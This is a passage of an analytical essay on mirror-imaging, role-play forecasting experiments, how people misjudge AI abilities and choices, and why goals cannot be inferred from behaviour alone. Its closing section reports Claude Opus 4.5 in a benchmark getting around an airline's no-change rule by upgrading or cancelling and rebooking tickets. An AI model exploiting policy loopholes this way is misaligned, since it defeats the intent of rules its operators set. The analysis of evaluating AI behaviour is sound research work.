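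Mirror-imaging is only part of the explanation. Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and American reconnaissance had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to contradict him. The American armed services also had different interests. In June 1961, air force intelligence, whose service would operate most of America's own long-range missiles, believed the Soviets had at least 120 launchers, while army and navy intelligence believed they had only a few. A shared habit of reasoning like Americans cannot explain this difference, since all three services were American. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, Alain Enthoven, an economist who joined the Pentagon in 1961, has described overestimating Russian strength as a more general tendency.

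Rejecting mirror-imaging does not guarantee a better estimate either, as Team B's own overestimates show.

### Thinking about a role and acting it out

People who misjudge an opponent are usually advised to take the opponent's point of view. Kent was sceptical of formal attempts to do so, arguing that a "red team" assigned to imitate the enemy will not necessarily do it well. Heuer was more hopeful, but only about groups that act out the roles and respond to one another. He wrote that merely imagining how a foreign leader will react is not role-playing and does not free analysts from their habits of thought.

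Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong compared two ways of predicting decisions in conflicts, thinking about what each party would do and acting out the parties' roles. In *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011), participants read descriptions of nine real conflicts and of everyone involved, then considered what each party would want to do and how likely it was to happen. They chose from lists of three to six possible decisions, on which random guessing would be right 28% of the time. The novices, 103 students of organisational behaviour, were right in 33% of their 107 forecasts. The experts, 27 naval postgraduate students, were right in 31% of their 101. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

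Green and Armstrong call the first method role thinking and the second simulated interaction. The simulations came from earlier experiments, and *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) describes how they worked. Each participant received a description of a single role and then of the conflict. In the two conflicts Green ran himself, participants also wore name badges and could hold formal meetings or talk privately. A session ended when the group reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. The researchers used the group's decision as its forecast.

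In one conflict, nurses went on strike because management offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Two participants played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator, whose help the others had to accept if they could not agree within 30 minutes. The outcome matched the real one in 18 of 22 groups.

Other people predicted the decisions without a simulation. For the 2002 study, Green wrote to 558 game theorists, who study the mathematics of strategic choice, and 21 of them made forecasts. The forecasters in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) included specialists in conflict management and industrial relations, who used whatever method they liked. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added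 three new conflicts and combined the results. The table shows average accuracy across conflicts, weighting each conflict equally.

| Method | Forecasters | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 8 | None | 28% |
| Unaided judgement | Students | 8 | 354 | 31% |
| Unaided judgement | Experts on conflict and related fields | 8 | 106 | 32% |
| Knowledge of game theory | Game theorists | 8 | 101 | 31% |
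| Role thinking | Students | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Role thinking | Naval postgraduates | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Simulated interaction | Students | 8 | 105 | 62% |

These results surprised people. Before giving talks on the subject, the researchers asked 77 audience members what accuracy they expected. The median guess was 45% for experts, 50% for game theorists and 40% for simulations by novices. Experience did not help much. Conflict experts with less than five years of experience were right in 36% of their forecasts and more experienced ones in 29%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

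Green and Armstrong's explanation is that a conflict involves too many reactions to reactions for anyone to think through. A participant in a simulation doesn't need to predict the other side's third reply, because another participant makes it.

This differs from the usual account of mirror-imaging, in which the evaluator goes wrong because the opponent thinks differently. The students in the simulations were also reasoning as themselves. One simulated conflict was a 1975 dispute over Euphrates water between Iraq and Syria, both military dictatorships. Nine of the ten student groups that acted it out reached the real outcome, compared with 75% of game theorists' forecasts and 51% of other students'. One conflict with three possible answers is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can sometimes predict a very different opponent without learning to think like one, if they face the same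 pressures and someone pushes back. The result doesn't show whether this holds for AI systems, whose choices people also try to predict from their own.

A company may run a simulation and still not believe the result. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity generator, had its executives play the managers of competing companies before a new market structure took effect in 1999. The executives behaved so differently from how they thought competitors should and would behave that they ignored the result. One of the company's managers later told Green that the simulation had correctly predicted what happened. This is one manager's recollection, but it illustrates mirror-imaging well, because the executives trusted their idea of sensible behaviour over what they had just done themselves.

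### How far to trust the experiments

Green acknowledges that eight conflicts is a small sample, but simulation beat the game theorists in all eight, by between 15 and 52 percentage points and by 31 on average. If the eight were a random sample of conflicts, the true average advantage would probably lie between about 20 and 41 points. The more serious problem is that the researchers chose conflicts for which they could easily find information, and those may differ from the ones that intelligence analysts face.

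They may also have chosen conflicts with surprising outcomes. In one, Dutch artists demanded financial support and the government gave in. Random guessing would have been right 17% of the time, but students using unaided judgement were right in 5% of their forecasts, experts in 10% and game theorists in 6%. People who do worse than guessing usually share a plausible expectation that turned out to be wrong. If such cases are over-represented, the finding that experts do no better than guessing may not hold for ordinary conflicts. Green checked whether simulation helped only where game theorists did badly. Simulation produced 45% fewer errors than game theorists did in the four conflicts they found hardest and 49% fewer in the other four, so its advantage does not seem to depend on hard cases.

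The comparison also excluded one of the original six conflicts, a dispute over a drug called Panalba in which the participants all played board members of the company that made it. Game theorists were right in 84% of their forecasts there, and role-players in 76%. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) left it out because the consumers on the other side were absent, so the simulation involved no interaction between opponents. That reason is sensible, and Armstrong had proposed the principle before, but the exclusion also removed the only conflict in which the game theorists won. Adding it to the eight later conflicts raises the game theorists' average to 37% and the role-players' to 63%, which still leaves a large gap.

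The multiple-choice answers make the forecasts easier than real ones. Green reports that for six of the eight conflicts, the researchers compiled the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, when they already knew which decision to include. An analyst predicting an unresolved conflict may never think of the right answer. The role-players also knew that they would have to match their decision to one on the list, which could have steered their discussions. Forecasters using the other methods saw the same lists, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the figure of about 60%.

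Green asked five people to rate, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. For three conflicts, most raters thought no option fully matched what had happened. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6 on this measure, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the ranking stayed the same.

*Role Thinking* (2014), a blog review of the 2011 study, points out a separate weakness in the comparison with role thinking. Individuals did the role thinking, while groups did the simulations, so some of the difference might come from working in a group. Green and Armstrong assumed that groups would gain little from role thinking, but they did not test this. Pooling separate opinions does not seem to be enough to match the simulations. The most common forecast among the game theorists was right in only three of the eight conflicts, whereas the most common result of the simulations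 was right in seven. But this does not rule out a benefit from discussion, which lets people correct each other.

The test of role thinking also does not rule out a modest benefit. With 107 forecasts, the novices' 33% accuracy has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and more if forecasts about the same conflict tend to be wrong together. Role thinking might therefore improve on guessing by about ten points, but it is very unlikely to be as accurate as the simulations were.

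The experiments also did not really test game theory. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations of their forecasts and rated their use of the theory at an average of 2.2 out of 10. Green later found no evidence that any of the game theorists had built a formal model. When other researchers suggested that he had picked unsuitable conflicts, he chose the three new ones from the kinds that game theorists themselves had tried to predict. The game theorists' accuracy on these was 39%, up from 26% on the earlier five, while simulation reached 63%.

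Green and Armstrong have promoted role-playing as well as studied it. In Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Armstrong wrote that in a career that began in 1960 he had never seen a forecasting method improve accuracy so much. He also disclosed that, with the editor's permission, he had told Green the *International Journal of Forecasting* would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to any substantive concerns from reviewers. Armstrong had expected the reviewers to reject it for challenging established beliefs. He conceded that the experimenters had a hypothesis in advance, which might have influenced participants, and invited believers in game theory to repeat the study.

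In 2005 Green could find no research comparing such methods apart from his own and Armstrong's. The two men also wrote the 2011 study and took its 60% figure from simulations that had already been run, so it is not an independent replication. The new conflicts of 2005 are better support, because new groups acted them out and predicted the outcomes as accurately as the earlier groups had, but Green still ran the experiments. The evidence is good enough to justify trying a simulation, which costs little when students or junior analysts can play the parts, but it is too narrow for an intelligence agency to estimate how often the result will be right.

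### Forecasts of decisions and estimates of capability

All these experiments asked participants to predict decisions, such as whether a union would strike or a government would go to war. The descriptions told them what they needed to know about each side's means, so they didn't have to work out how many missiles a state had built or whether its torpedoes would run in shallow water. Students acting as Japanese admirals in 1941 would not have discovered the wooden fins that let torpedoes do this.

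Predicting an opponent's decisions can still correct an estimate of its capability when the capability depends on them. The Soviet Union did not have hundreds of intercontinental missiles in 1961, partly because its leaders had decided not to mass-produce the first model. A simulation might have suggested that decision, but only if the players had known how cumbersome the missile was. Analysts in 1958 knew little about that.

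Playing the opponent can reveal a capability directly if the players have to make a plan work. Heuer suggests that someone responsible for a building's security should assign a person or small group to plan an attack on it, because they will look for weaknesses that a routine review might miss. Yarnell's raid in 1932 went further by using real ships and aircraft, and he arrived undetected. Such an exercise can prove that an attack is possible with the players' means, but if it fails, the real opponent may still have a better attack.

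## Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

Projection of human difficulty means expecting an AI system to fail at what people find hard and succeed at what they find easy. People often predict AI systems from what they know about people, much as an analyst who mirror-images predicts a foreign government from their own reasoning. A teacher who sees a pupil fail to add two fractions can fairly conclude that the pupil will not manage calculus, but the same conclusion about an AI system may be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) note in *Human Learning about AI* that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but failed to count the r's in "strawberry".

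This expectation works well for people. Designers of school tests often assume that a person of ability a solves a problem of difficulty d with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with a problem in place of the opponent. Everyone does worse as problems get harder, but weaker people's success rate falls proportionally faster. Solving a hard problem is therefore stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one.

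Dreyfuss and Raux's model of human projection describes an evaluator who applies this reasoning to an AI but gets the difficulties wrong:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI.

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. At 0 the evaluator knows what the AI finds hard, and at 1 they assume it finds exactly the same things hard as people do.

### The same evidence about a person and an AI

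Suppose an evaluator thinks a person is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics, and thinks the same of an AI. A strong person solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak person solves 70% and 10%. The AI's success doesn't depend on what people find hard, so a strong AI solves 85% of problems of either type, and a weak one solves 60%. Bayes' rule then gives the following probabilities.

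| What the evaluator has seen | Chance that the person is strong | Chance that the AI is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| A failure on an easy problem | 14% | 27% |
| A success on a hard problem | 86% | 59% |
| Both | 50% | 35% |

An evaluator who judges the AI by the figures for people will underestimate it after it fails the easy task, giving 14% when the right answer is 27%. They will overestimate it after it succeeds at the hard task, giving 86% when the right answer is 59%. After seeing both results, the evaluator will think that they cancel out, as they would for a person, and will overestimate the AI again.

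The evaluator's forecasts are even less accurate. A person has a 17% chance of solving the next hard problem after failing an easy one, and a 53% chance after solving a hard one. The AI's chances are 67% and 75%, so a single result should hardly change what the evaluator expects of it.

### ChatGPT and school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux measured projection with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schools. They defined human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong. In August 2023 they gave each problem once to ChatGPT 3.5, which solved 82%, compared with 67% for the average person. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, and human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in its results.

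Next, 911 paid participants predicted ChatGPT's success, and 222 predicted that of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person would answer each one correctly. The average estimate for ChatGPT, 80%, was almost exactly right. But participants gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems, which was about ten points too high, and 65% on the hardest, which was about 15 points too low. For every ten-point rise in human difficulty, estimates fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.5 for a person.

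People thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than other people, and difficulty matters less for someone very able, so the smaller slope for ChatGPT doesn't necessarily mean that they projected only half of human difficulty onto it. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope of 3.5, close to the slope for ChatGPT.

Next, each participant saw the result of one more problem and revised an estimate for a different, hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions imply that a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations of ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered expectations by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. When participants were predicting a person's performance, these differences were about 16 and 11 points. An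 accurate forecaster of ChatGPT would have ignored the difficulty of the extra problem, but participants had no way to know this. Dreyfuss and Raux accept that people may project because they have little information, in which case projection is a reasonable first guess rather than a simple bias.

Seeing an AI's results does not always correct this expectation. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI and saw whether each choice succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both, so it was best to use the AI only for the hard ones. When the AI was named "Morgan" and presented as humanlike, 34% of participants still chose it for both types at the end, compared with 15% when it was presented as a "black box". These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the "black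 box" group was also less likely to choose the AI for both types, but no more likely to make the best choice, perhaps because many participants misjudged which problems people found hard.

### Strange mistakes by a parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that staff have checked, so its mistakes are typically good advice about something else. One user who asked which car seat to buy got advice on where to install it, and another got a comparison of baby food brands. Parents rated such pairs of answers as equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be more likely to give the installation advice by mistake.

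The main experiment had 905 participants who were parents or expecting a child. Each saw Dewey give three useful answers and then two useless ones, which were understandable mistakes for one group and bizarre mistakes for the other. The bizarre mistakes reduced participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust in it by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the group that saw bizarre mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group (about six people) used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the second (about 15), so the evidence for an effect on actual use is weak.

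Both groups judged the same chatbot, so their different opinions of its accuracy cannot both be right. Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people read too much into the bizarre mistakes, because Dewey usually gives useful answers. But participants did not know how Dewey worked, and an experiment with one chatbot can't rule out that bizarre mistakes are a sign of poor performance in chatbots generally.

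A model may also fail an easy task because of how it was tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstands the wording. A language model's result can depend on the format of the question or a limit on the length of its answer. Testers also sometimes give people instructions and practice but give models neither. The opposite mistake is to read humanlike abilities into a model's output too readily.

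### How people generalise from one answer to another

The mathematics experiments covered one subject, but Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across many. Their "human generalisation function" gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly once they have seen its answer to another. To measure it, they asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to logic.

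For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change anyone's expectations for the other. To find pairs that would, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people change their beliefs. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simpler method based only on whether the earlier answer was right. People therefore generalise in fairly regular ways, some of which resemble assuming that AI finds hard what people find hard. In one example, BERT predicted that a wrong answer to a basic colour question would be likely to change people's expectations for a complex chemistry question, but a right answer would not.

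When people expect AI to find hard what they find hard, a more capable model can be less useful. Vafa and colleagues describe two models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user recognises the weaker model's limits, asks it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. The same user sees the stronger model solve multivariable calculus problems and assumes it can do all simpler mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of its answers will be wrong.

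To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them by how well people's beliefs matched their performance:

score = average of [y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)] / average of [y + α × (1 − y)].

y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 otherwise, b is the probability the person assigns to a correct answer, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Someone who gives wrong answers this weight should rely on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379), where Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392. This is probably because people who see more correct answers become more confident in general, including about questions the model will get wrong.

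However, the difference between GPT-4's and Alpaca's scores at the 99% threshold is tiny. Nearly all of the score there depends on how much people doubted the model's wrong answers, and the two scores imply that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 63% chance of being right, and Alpaca's 61%. Vafa and colleagues used 500 sampled pairs of questions and used BERT to predict people's beliefs instead of asking them directly. Their formula also divides by the weighted number of answers, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score at this threshold. The result is good evidence that people failed to anticipate either model's mistakes, but weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm in use.

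### Predicting an AI's choices

People also misjudge AI systems on questions that have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment in which 300 Americans made nine economic decisions, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus if their prediction was close to the average choice of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows four of the decisions.

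| Decision | People's average choice | Their average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always pays more | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two thirds of the group's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

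In all nine decisions, participants' average prediction of the AI's choice was about four to 12 times as far from GPT-4o's average choice as from their own. For the bet on tripling the tokens, they expected the AI to risk slightly more than they did, but it risked far less.

Participants also projected their own preferences onto the AI. A participant who gave away ten tokens more than another expected the AI to give about 3.5 more. Generous participants also predicted more generosity in a tenth problem that they had not faced themselves, so they were not simply repeating their earlier answers. Frequent users of AI did not predict its choices more accurately than other participants.

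In a follow-up, 300 other people predicted the choices of human participants. They projected their own preferences about as strongly as the first group did, but their average predictions were much more accurate. Projection therefore causes larger errors when the agent's choices differ from people's. GPT-4o might have chosen differently if the researchers had let it write out its reasoning before answering.

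### Expecting an AI's abilities to move together

In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Two thirds of the participants learned the true scores after each set.

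Participants who got no feedback expected an AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, but expected another person to beat them by only 0.8. Feedback reduced this gap, but after 16 sets participants still rated the more accurate AIs about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues then used item response theory, the statistics behind the curve for school tests, to estimate how strongly participants thought ability in one topic correlated with ability in another. The true correlations were similar for people and AIs, but participants who received feedback expected much stronger ones for an AI. If the AI did badly at art history, they lowered their expectations for the other topics too.

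Participants did notice some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, since a model that assumed a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one that assumed a single general ability. They also relied less on their own experience when judging an AI than when judging other people. When participants who received no feedback thought they had done badly on a set, they expected other people to do worse on it too, but hardly changed their estimate for the AI. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that how hard a task is for people affects predictions for an AI less than predictions for people.

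### A diagram experiment with a different result

If people draw strong conclusions from an AI's failures on easy tasks, those failures should also make them less willing to use it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from simple chains of boxes to more complex ones. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

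The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Someone who cared only about expected winnings would make these bids if they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, but the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the examples. Part of the difference may be due to caution and to participants having to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves.

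The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which is not a statistically significant difference. Given the margin of error, though, easy errors could have lowered bids by up to about three cents more than hard ones did, roughly the effect of two additional errors.

Participants had also seen ten results in a clear pattern, while Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one before revising their estimates. People who notice that a tool fails on simple diagrams can bid less for those and more for complex ones, which may leave their average bid unchanged. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people can accept a strange pattern of errors if it is easy to learn.

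Two other results fit projection better. Easy errors lowered participants' opinion of how useful AI is to them more than hard errors did. And among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, those who saw five easy errors bid less than those who saw five hard ones. But the researchers had not predicted the result for this group, so it needs a new test.

### Which findings should last

Newer models have surpassed the ones tested in these studies, but many of the findings are about people. Participants predicted ChatGPT's performance from how hard tasks are for people, GPT-4o's choices from their own preferences, and an AI's trivia scores from a general impression of ability. They could do the same with any model. He and colleagues expect people's tendency to project their own preferences to be especially durable, since people with different preferences will make different predictions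 about the same AI, whatever it chooses. The result for people who rarely read about AI suggests that familiarity may still weaken some of these habits, although He and colleagues found little effect of experience.

The size and direction of people's errors depend on the model. The finding of an 82% success rate at every level of difficulty applies to ChatGPT in August 2023, and the finding of generosity applies to GPT-4o. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions that AI has since contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the motion of fluids. Models that can do this presumably solve nearly all school problems. Anyone who still gives them a 65% chance on the hardest ones would underestimate them by about 35 points, and could hardly overestimate them on the easy ones.

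### How uneven current models are

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and their colleagues at Google tested 18 current models on 544 tasks that people find easy, grouped into sets of four similar tasks. The best five models succeeded in 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a set. Occasional lapses explain most of this drop. If a model succeeds 97% of the time and its failures are independent, it gets all four tasks right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The best five also solved at least one task in every set, so when one of them fails an easy task, the cause is more likely a lapse than a missing ability.

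Vision is the main exception and accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found a much larger gap on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The human sample was small, but all three people scored above 94%, with an average of 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the puzzles and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. The test dates from July 2026 and doesn't cover the newest models.

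Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that Claude Fable 5.2's abilities are still "jagged", meaning uneven, but that the unevenness is harder to describe now that it is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. This is one experienced user's impression. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes unevenness between fields, with very rapid progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity but modest effects on the work of lawyers, architects and salespeople. His evidence is indirect, because a profession may change slowly even when models could do much of its work.

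How long a programming task takes people helps to predict whether a model will complete it, but *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) reports that models' success rate falls more steeply than people's as tasks get longer. The tasks a model completes 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those it completes half the time, while for people they are one twenty-fifth as long. Anthropic's Mythos model completes half of tasks that take a person 16 hours, so it should complete 80% of those that take about three hours. People who completed half of the 16-hour tasks would reach 80% only on tasks of about 40 minutes. An evaluator who expected Mythos to follow the human curve would therefore underestimate it on tasks shorter than 16 hours and overestimate it on longer ones.

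## Inferring intent from behaviour that fits several goals

A school mathematics problem has a known goal, so a tester can count a wrong answer as a failure. Elsewhere, an evaluator often has to infer the goal from the same behaviour they use to judge capability. An odd action may be a mistake, or it may be a good way to pursue a goal the evaluator doesn't know about. The Go commentators who counted points mistook AlphaGo's safe moves for slack play because they assumed the wrong goal. The same missiles could support both Team B's view of Soviet aims and the official estimates, because a state may build missiles either to deter a war or to win one.

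*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be heading erratically toward a fixed destination. She may also have changed her mind about where to go, or finished an errand that the observer missed, such as posting a letter, and set off for her next destination. Only the first explanation implies that she is bad at getting where she wants to go. Under the other two, she may be perfectly efficient, and an observer who judges her erratic is wrong about her goal.

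### Inverse planning

Planning means working out which actions will achieve a goal. In inverse planning, an observer starts with the actions and works back to the goal, using Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the last factor is the prior probability of each goal. For the middle factor, the observer needs a model of how an agent with a given goal would act. In the model that Baker and colleagues use, every step costs something until the agent reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational agent takes the shortest path. They allow for mistakes by making better actions more probable instead of certain:

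P(action | goal, environment) ∝ e^(β × value of the action).

An action's value is the negative of the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking that action. When β is large, the agent almost always chooses the best action, and when β is 0, it moves at random.

The observer's conclusion depends heavily on β. Suppose an agent steps left towards goal A when it could have stepped right towards goal B. Before the step, both goals seem equally likely, and a step away from the agent's goal is two units worse than a step towards it.

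| Assumed β | Probability that the goal is A |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −2 | 2% |

An agent with a β of −2 would tend to do the opposite of what its goal requires. The observer therefore has to judge how well the agent plans before they can infer anything about its goal from the step.

Baker and colleagues compared their models with the judgements of 16 people, who watched dots move through simple mazes and rated how likely each dot was to be heading for each of three marked places. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the place just behind the wall, since it could have gone through the gap. The model in which agents occasionally change their goals matched the ratings best.

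The experiment shows how people infer goals, but not how often they are right. The researchers told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal, so participants did not have to judge whether a dot was competent. The models also assume that the agent knows the whole maze. An agent that has not noticed the gap will also go round the wall, and an observer who assumes that it knows about the gap will wrongly rule out the place behind the gap as its goal. Baker and colleagues sketch a broader model that would infer an agent's beliefs as well as its goal, but this gives the observer another way to explain the same path.

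### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer cannot work out both an agent's goal and the quality of its planning from behaviour alone. This holds however much behaviour the observer sees, and even if the observer prefers simple explanations.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by its reward function and its planner. The reward function, R, expresses the agent's goal as a score for every action in every situation. The planner, p, turns a goal into behaviour and includes all the agent's skill, errors and biases. The result is the agent's policy, π, which specifies what it does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, so watching for longer would provide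 no new information.

Without a preference for simplicity, any goal fits the observed behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its goal and always produces that behaviour. Someone who acts on the wrong goal can do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result that, for any course of action, some possible reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

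The natural remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They construct three strange explanations that are about as simple as any explanation can be. Suppose a man carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry.

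| Explanation | His goal | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To stay dry and carry little | He does what serves the goal |
| No goal | None | He follows the umbrella rule whatever his goal |
| Behaviour as the goal | One point for doing exactly what he does | He takes the action with the most points |
| Behaviour as the thing to avoid | Minus one point for doing exactly what he does | He takes the action with the fewest points |

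All four explanations predict the same behaviour in all weathers. To see why the last three are so simple, start with the simplest explanation that fits, whatever it is. A short extra piece of program applies its planner to its reward function, which gives π. Another short piece turns π into any of the three strange explanations. For example, it can build the "behaviour as the goal" reward function by checking whether an action is the one that π prescribes. If the extra pieces have a combined length of at most c, then

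complexity of each strange explanation ≤ complexity of the simplest explanation + c.

The value of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the ordinary explanation takes a single character and every other explanation is very long, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to reasonable languages, in which c is small.

A similar trick reverses any explanation that pairs a planner p with a goal R. Let −p be the planner that treats every goal as p would treat its opposite. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two reversals cancel out. The man with the umbrella might want to get wet and always choose the worst way of doing so. Reversing both parts takes only a few more symbols, so we cannot use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

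Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that the ordinary explanation of a person is much more complex than the three strange ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with informal arguments. If the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity would neither favour the strange explanations nor rule them out, and the reversed explanation would still be about as simple as the ordinary one.

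### Adding assumptions or changing the situation

People judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as sensible behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Baker and colleagues' model contains such assumptions. Its β is positive, which excludes agents that work against their own goals, and its possible goals are all places in the maze, which excludes the goal of moving exactly as the dot moved.

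The formula with β treats mistakes as random, but people repeat many of their mistakes. Someone who always underestimates how long a journey takes will keep arriving late, and an observer who expects only random errors will eventually conclude that this person likes being late.

Some people have suggested other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not exclude the explanation that the agent has no goal. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three strange explanations, but it would allow mixtures of them, such as that a man has no goal on weekdays and that his goal at weekends is to do exactly what he does.

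Another approach is to watch the agent in a different situation. In an example from the same paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the better hand takes the money. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

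If Alice knew that Bob had the tens, she would fold to save her money or call to flatter him, so her choice would reveal which she wanted. But this works only if she chooses sensibly in both hands. The theorem assumes the observer already knows what Alice would do in every possible hand, and even that behaviour is consistent with her always picking the worst action for her goal. So changing the situation can distinguish two goals only if the observer assumes something about how the agent pursues them. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest looking at whether Alice bases her decision on the cards, which would suggest she wants money, or on Bob's manner, which would suggest she wants to flatter him. For a human Alice, that would require knowing which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

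### An upgraded airline ticket

Testers can change an AI agent's situation by rewriting its instructions. Anthropic did this in the simulated flight-booking case from Sierra's τ²-bench benchmark, where a grader failed Claude Opus 4.5 (released in November 2025) for using a loophole in an airline's policy instead of refusing the customer's request. The policy forbids changes to flights on basic economy tickets, but it lets all customers change cabin and lets customers with better tickets change their flights. When customers with basic economy tickets asked for different flights, Opus 4.5 sometimes upgraded the ticket and then changed the flights. In other cases it cancelled the booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification".

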